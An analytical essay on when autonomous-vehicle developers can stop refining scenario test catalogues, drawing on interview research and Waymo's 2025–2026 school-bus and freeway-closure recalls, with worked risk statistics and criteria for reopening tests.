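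The reply works only if the car can detect when it needs help, and Koopman notes that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in these situations. The remote assistant also has to understand what is happening, have enough time and control to act, and avoid mistakes that the car can't correct. Several cars may need help at once, as in the Atlanta storm, so the 300 successes should include some such cases. Koopman thinks acceptable performance could easily be a decade away, if it is possible at all.

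Waymo's crash record suggests a less pessimistic view of the total risk. Its low estimated rate of injury-causing crashes already reflects the surprises its cars met, whether or not anyone had listed them. A heavy tail makes it hard to reduce risk one scenario at a time, but a company can still measure how often its cars injure people. Waymo's mileage so far gives a less certain estimate for deaths, which are much rarer. It also can't show how the cars would perform in an earthquake or a hurricane that none of them has yet been through.

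## Stopping refinement too early

Whatever the statistics suggest about unseen scenarios, someone eventually has to decide that the catalogue is good enough for the vehicle to enter service. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, at nine companies in six countries, about how they make such decisions. The interviewees combine several criteria:

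| Basis for the decision | How interviewees apply it |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Compare the results with requirements written before the tests began |
| Coverage and performance | Use the scores to decide whether more tests are needed |
| Mileage | Release the vehicle in phases, each with a mileage target |
| Data saturation | Go ahead once there are enough driving data and the vehicle keeps behaving as expected |
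| Comparison | Treat certification scenarios as a minimum and human driving statistics as a higher standard |
| Judgement | Rely on experience when it is unclear how much testing is enough |
| Time and resources | Accept known limitations when the schedule or the equipment allows no more tests |

None of the nine interviewees reported an established method for judging whether scenario coverage is sufficient. The sample is small, and the researchers already had contact with seven of them. If one company in ten had such a method, a random sample of nine companies would still have a 39% chance of including none that did. But the finding fits the published coverage measures, which leave the team to choose a threshold. One interviewee uses structured safety arguments and still finds it difficult to say what counts as "safe enough".

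If a team stops refining its catalogue because time has run out, that doesn't show what the catalogue still lacks. Data saturation is a better reason to stop, but one of the two interviewees who described it also said it was hard to know how much road data is enough. A vehicle can behave as expected for months even though its catalogue has serious gaps.

### Why a quiet period can mislead

The categories may be too coarse to show anything new. Suppose a catalogue has one entry for a stopped school bus, and the team has 400 recordings that match it. In 240 of them the bus is ahead of the car, in 157 it faces the car from the opposite lane, and in three the car arrives from a side street. The entry looks well supported, but the team knows almost nothing about approaches from a side street, where the body of the bus can hide its stop arm. The number of categories can change whether the data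 are sufficient, as with the motorway recordings, which were sufficient with 64 categories but not with 128. Before it stops refining, a team can split its largest categories and check whether any of the parts are nearly empty.

Engineers may also have tuned the software to the listed scenarios. Suppose these make up 98% of what a car encounters on the road, and the car fails in one in 1,000 of them and one in 20 of the rest. That is about 2.0 failures per 1,000 encounters. The engineers work through the failed tests until the car fails in only one listed scenario in 10,000. Its failure rate in tests is now a tenth of what it was, but on the road it still fails about 1.1 times per 1,000 encounters. If the changes also doubled its failure rate in unlisted scenarios, the total would be 2.1, slightly worse than before. To detect this, a team can keep some scenarios hidden from the engineers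 who adjust the software. Once the engineers have used a hidden scenario to correct a fault, the team has to replace it.

A fix can work in every case covered by its scenario definition and still leave much of the problem unsolved. Suppose a fleet enters closed lanes 100 times a year, 60 times because the software misreads traffic cones and 40 times because the map is out of date. Engineers correct the first fault, replay the 60 recordings and find that the car now stays out of the lane in all of them, but the outdated map still causes 40 incidents a year. The team therefore also needs tests that start from the outcome, "the car is in a closed lane", and cover every cause anyone can think of.

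Finally, the system or the site may change after the team freezes the list. A developer may alter one part of the software without realising another part depends on it, or a customer may give a robot a new task. Even an unchanged design can behave differently in the vehicle. One interviewee told Song and colleagues that neural networks may do so after engineers convert and optimise them for limited onboard computers.

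### The school-bus recall of December 2025

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is in. Waymo's software also moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. This behavior conflicts with the stopping rule if the software classifies a car that is waiting for a bus as blocking it.

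In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo says that this feature had existed for some time but caused the behaviour only after the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. Some cars then classified themselves as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

| Date | Event |
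|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on; this is the first known event |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
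| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,067 systems |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a stopped school bus in Austin |
| 25 March | Another does the same in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo's recall reports do not include its scenario catalogue, so any link between these events and scenario refinement is an inference. The catalogue very probably contained a stopped school bus, and earlier software may have passed every test with one. After August, the outcome also depended on whether the software classified the car as blocking someone. A test in which the bus is alone at the kerb might never trigger that classification. In that case, the catalogue entry for the stopped bus would need to include other priority vehicles nearby and positions in which the car is close to the bus's path.

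The time of year may have contributed too. American schools close for much of the summer, so test vehicles on the road in the weeks before 20 August would have encountered few school buses with their lights flashing.

Releasing software in stages offers limited protection against an event this rare. The 12 police citations that Waymo linked to the fault came between 25 September and 14 November, or about one every four days across the fleet. If only 5% of the cars had the new software, the rate would fall to about one every 85 days, and there would be about a 70% chance of seeing no citations in four weeks. This may be why the first known event came only after the release had reached most of the fleet.

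NHTSA had begun its own investigation on 17 October in response to a media report about an incident in Atlanta, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). A Waymo car approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, past the stop arm and near children who were getting off. The incident was also dated 22 September, but neither document identifies it as the first event in Waymo's chronology. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before.

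On 24 November, a week after the fix had reached the last car, the director of the agency's defects office wrote to ask Waymo whether it had stopped operating during school pick-up and drop-off times, as the Austin school district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district had documented 19 illegal passes, but Waymo connected only 12 citations with the fault across all its cities. At least seven of the Austin incidents therefore led to no citation, fell outside the dates of those 12, or had a different cause. A developer that counts only citations would underestimate the problem.

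### Incidents after the fix

At least three Waymo cars passed school buses after the update was complete, Austin officials told The Washington Times (2025). These reports came within a month, when the company had little service data to judge the fix. At the earlier rate, Waymo would have expected three or four citations in the 15 days between the end of the update and the Safety Board's decision. Even if it had received none, it could have been 95% confident only that the rate was below one every five days, which is barely lower than the earlier rate. Showing a 90% reduction would have taken about 128 days without a citation, with the same amount of driving near school buses. The evidence for the fix therefore had to come mostly from tests, which depend on how the team defined the scenario.

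The incident of 12 January shows how a definition can be too narrow. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that the car stopped and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, without a crash. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, including one just before the assistant answered.

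Waymo had said in its recall that the fault was the car giving too much weight to getting out of the way. On the NTSB's account, this car drove on because a human assistant gave it a wrong answer. The car could pass every test for the original fault and still make this error. A broader scenario definition would be "the car passes a school bus with active signals, for any reason". Its parameters would include what the assistant can see, how long the answer takes and whether it is correct. The team would also have to specify what the car does when the answer contradicts its own sensors.

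The NTSB is also investigating the 25 March incident, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman concludes that the recall did not fully address the problem and expects the board's final report to take one to two years.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it identified in its investigation happened after Waymo completed the remedy on 17 November 2025. The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and look for the causes of the later incidents.

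"Most" also needs care, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. Suppose there were 40 incidents in the two months before the fix was complete, and 60 in about nine months of school term afterwards. Most incidents would have happened after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 20 to about seven. If all 60 had happened by the end of January, the rate would have hardly changed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the agency treats the total as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth. Either way, incidents continued after the update, so this scenario still needed work.

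Waymo said in its recall report that no collision resulted from the behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that in November 2026 the company said it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. Excluding the summer holiday, April to early November contains about 150 days, more than the 128 in the calculation above. Going that long without a citation suggests a large reduction, provided the police were equally attentive. The November 2025 fix may not be the cause, because the improvements may include later changes.

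The company also compares its cars with human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, its Safety Board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Waymo had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Like Waymo's overall crash record, this figure is weak evidence about a single scenario, because children getting off a bus are a tiny share of the pedestrians the cars meet.

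The absence of collisions is limited evidence for the same reason. School districts documented 25 illegal passes of school buses, 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta. Even if none ended in a collision, the collision risk per pass could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. The risk is almost certainly far lower, since the cars can still detect and avoid a child while passing a bus, but 25 events are too few to show how much lower.

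### Two freeway recalls in five months

Waymo's two freeway recalls raise a similar question about whether a fix covered enough of the hazard.

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed freeway ramps and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures, according to its June report to NHTSA. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. They had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June it decided to issue a recall.

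The measures taken after the Phoenix incidents suited those incidents, in which the closures were planned and marked with signs. Knowing about a closure in advance would not necessarily help a car that detects the cones and drives between them to avoid something else. The entry "car misses a ramp closure" was probably too narrow, though the restrictions may also have ended before all the measures worked as intended.

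In its June report, Waymo promised software that would keep cars out of construction zones and detect when they were in one. According to the amended report that NHTSA received on 2 July, the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved the response to emergency vehicles in these zones and enabled remote staff to help more. It started installing the software on 16 June, let cars back onto freeways from 25 June and finished installing it on 29 June.

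The November recall has a broader description. It concerns cars that "inadvertently enter and continue driving in a closed freeway lane", in the words of The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the numbers:

| | June 2026 (26E035) | November 2026 (26E086) |
|---|---|---|
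| Hazard | Entering a construction zone and driving through it at speed | Entering a closed lane and continuing in it |
| Incidents listed | 6 in April, 7 on 18 May | 8 from 1 October to 6 November, 3 on 9 November |
| Vehicles | 3,871 | 4,488 |
| Driving systems | Fifth generation | Fifth and sixth generation |
| Immediate measure | Restricted freeway driving | No freeway driving |
| Software remedy | Installed by 29 June | Still in development at the end of November |

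Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the November incidents, but the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

The change from "construction zone" to "closed lane" looks like a refinement of the definition, since a lane can be closed for many reasons. But the narrowness of the earlier definition can't explain all the incidents. Rivers reports that three of the cars drove into an active construction zone, the hazard Waymo had described in June, so those cars failed in a scenario that was already defined.

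There are at least three possible reasons. The June tests may have included too few layouts of cones and signs. A later software release may have undone part of the fix, as the August release did with school buses, which would fit the list of incidents beginning on 1 October. The sixth-generation system may behave differently from the fifth. Waymo's engineers could distinguish between these explanations by rerunning the June tests on the software and hardware involved in November. A failure would mean that something has changed since June, while a pass would mean that the tests were missing whatever the cars encountered.

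A November incident fits a gap in the June remedy more closely. Police were slowing all the traffic on a freeway with a rolling roadblock when a Waymo car tried to overtake them on the shoulder. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone", so the improvement would not have applied if the car had no sign of construction around it. Rivers does not say whether there was any, so this explanation is a guess. Still, conditions like this deserve attention whenever a team closes an entry, and the team can ask what the car does when the condition is not met but everything else is the same. Waymo filed a separate recall the same day for cars that did not stay stopped for hand signals from the police, and had already updated the software for that.

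### The cost of refining for too long

Delaying deployment also leads to injuries if the vehicle is safer than the drivers it would replace. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles on certain roads, and a fleet could drive two million miles a week there with 82% fewer, the reduction Waymo estimates for its own cars. The fleet would prevent about 1.6 injury crashes a week, so delaying it for six months to refine the scenario catalogue would allow about 43 crashes that it could have prevented. If the extra refinement removes a tenth of the fleet's remaining crashes, it prevents another 0.036 a week. Making up for the delay would take about 23 years at that mileage, or a little over two years if the fleet grew tenfold after the delay.

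The company can also keep refining the catalogue after launch, which makes waiting look even worse. However, the calculation assumes someone knows the 82% figure before launch. Waymo derived it from many millions of driverless miles, and a company with a new system has no such record. If its cars turned out to be 20% worse than human drivers, a six-month delay would have prevented about ten injury crashes.

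An early launch can also set back the service. The 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November injured nobody, but because of them and the rolling roadblock, Waymo lost its freeway service in every city, along with any benefit the cars brought to freeways. A company that weighs delay against risk should include the chance that a regulator, or its own safety staff, will stop the service.

Endless refinement also leaves fewer test runs for each category in the catalogue. Suppose a team can do 10,000 test runs for each software version. With 100 categories, it can test each one 100 times. If a category has no failures, the team can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3%. With 1,000 categories, each gets only ten runs, and the limit rises to 26%. The longer catalogue lists more situations, but the tests would reveal only frequent failures in any of them. The team can merge entries,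 which loses detail, or give the riskier ones more runs, which leaves fewer for the rest.

A large catalogue also delays urgent fixes. Waymo's school-bus fix reached the first cars six days after the decision to release it. In 2022 the company allowed several weeks to test one software version against its collision-avoidance library, so by 2025 it had either a much faster process or a smaller set of tests for emergencies. A smaller set is reasonable when cars are passing school buses every few days. But it is more likely to miss an overly narrow definition, so the team should run the remaining tests as soon as the fix is out.

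How long refinement stays worthwhile also depends on whether Koopman's heavy-tail argument holds on real roads. If it does, a developer would do better to improve how the vehicle handles unfamiliar situations than to keep adding entries.

### Conditions for stopping and for starting again

Song and colleagues propose a framework in which a company that is unsure about its catalogue can release the vehicle, keep testing, restrict the ODD, collect more data or redesign the system. They derived the framework from the interviews, and nobody has yet tried it from start to finish in an industrial project.

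Restricting the domain works best when a hazard has a definite time or place. The Austin school district's request is a good example because school buses stop for children mostly at predictable hours. The service would lose a few hours on school days, a small loss compared with a recall. A restriction still needs a condition for lifting it. For the freeways in April, a condition based on the Phoenix incidents would have been that the cars respond to planned ramp closures. A condition based on the harm would have been that the cars stay out of construction zones, however they approach them. This would have taken longer to meet but might have prevented the seven incidents in May.

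Stating the residual risk makes such a condition measurable. Suppose a company allows its cars to enter at most one construction zone in every 10,000 they pass. To show this with 95% confidence, it needs about 30,000 passes without an entry. Twenty cars with trained drivers, each passing ten zones a day, would take 150 days. Waymo reopened the freeways 37 days after closing them in May. In that time, the same 20 cars would have made 7,400 passes, enough to rule out a rate above about one in 2,500 if no car entered a zone. The company would have to support the rest of the claim with simulation, or accept and report the higher rate.

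The company should state the risk of specific harms as well as the risk of the service as a whole. A service can have a very low overall crash rate while its cars break a law that protects children. Comparisons with human drivers have the same limitation. If human drivers illegally pass one stopped school bus in 100 and the cars pass one in 1,000, the cars break the law a tenth as often, but the school district will still want the violations to end.

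Monitoring can justify stopping refinement earlier only if it leads to quick action. All 12 citations involving school buses came after 22 September, when Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known event. The company decided on the fix 38 days after that event and finished installing it after 56. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in those 56 days. A car that drives past an extended stop arm has broken a clear rule, so the developer can decide beforehand that one such event is enough to reopen the entry. Without that decision, the importance of one slow pass is easier to see in hindsight than at the time, since the monitoring must have flagged many other events that week.

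The two cases suggest several other events that should have the same effect. The last row is more relevant to robots that work on a customer's site:

| Event | What to reopen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new release changes a part of the software that others rely on | Every entry in which the decision uses that part | Prediction of other road users, August 2025 |
| The same outcome happens after a fix | The definition, starting from the outcome | School buses in Austin, January 2026 |
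| The outcome happens by a new route | The condition for lifting the restriction | Cones in the Bay Area, May 2026 |
| An outside body counts more events than the developer | The rules for detecting and sorting events | The Austin school district's 19 incidents |
| The developer introduces new hardware | Tests passed only on the old hardware | Waymo's sixth-generation system |
| The season, site or task changes | Entries with little data from the new conditions | The start of a school year; a robot's move to a new ward |

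The release in the first row would have reopened a great many entries, because almost every decision a car makes in traffic depends on what it expects others to do. The developer can limit the work by starting with entries where the car has to remain still and a wrong prediction leads to a serious violation. The entry for a stopped school bus would be among the first.

A developer can reopen an entry while the vehicles stay in service. The developer can specify in advance which events require a review within a week and which require an immediate restriction, and name the person who can impose it. For example, a car entering a construction zone while people are working there requires an immediate restriction, while a slightly late stop at an empty crossing can wait for the review.
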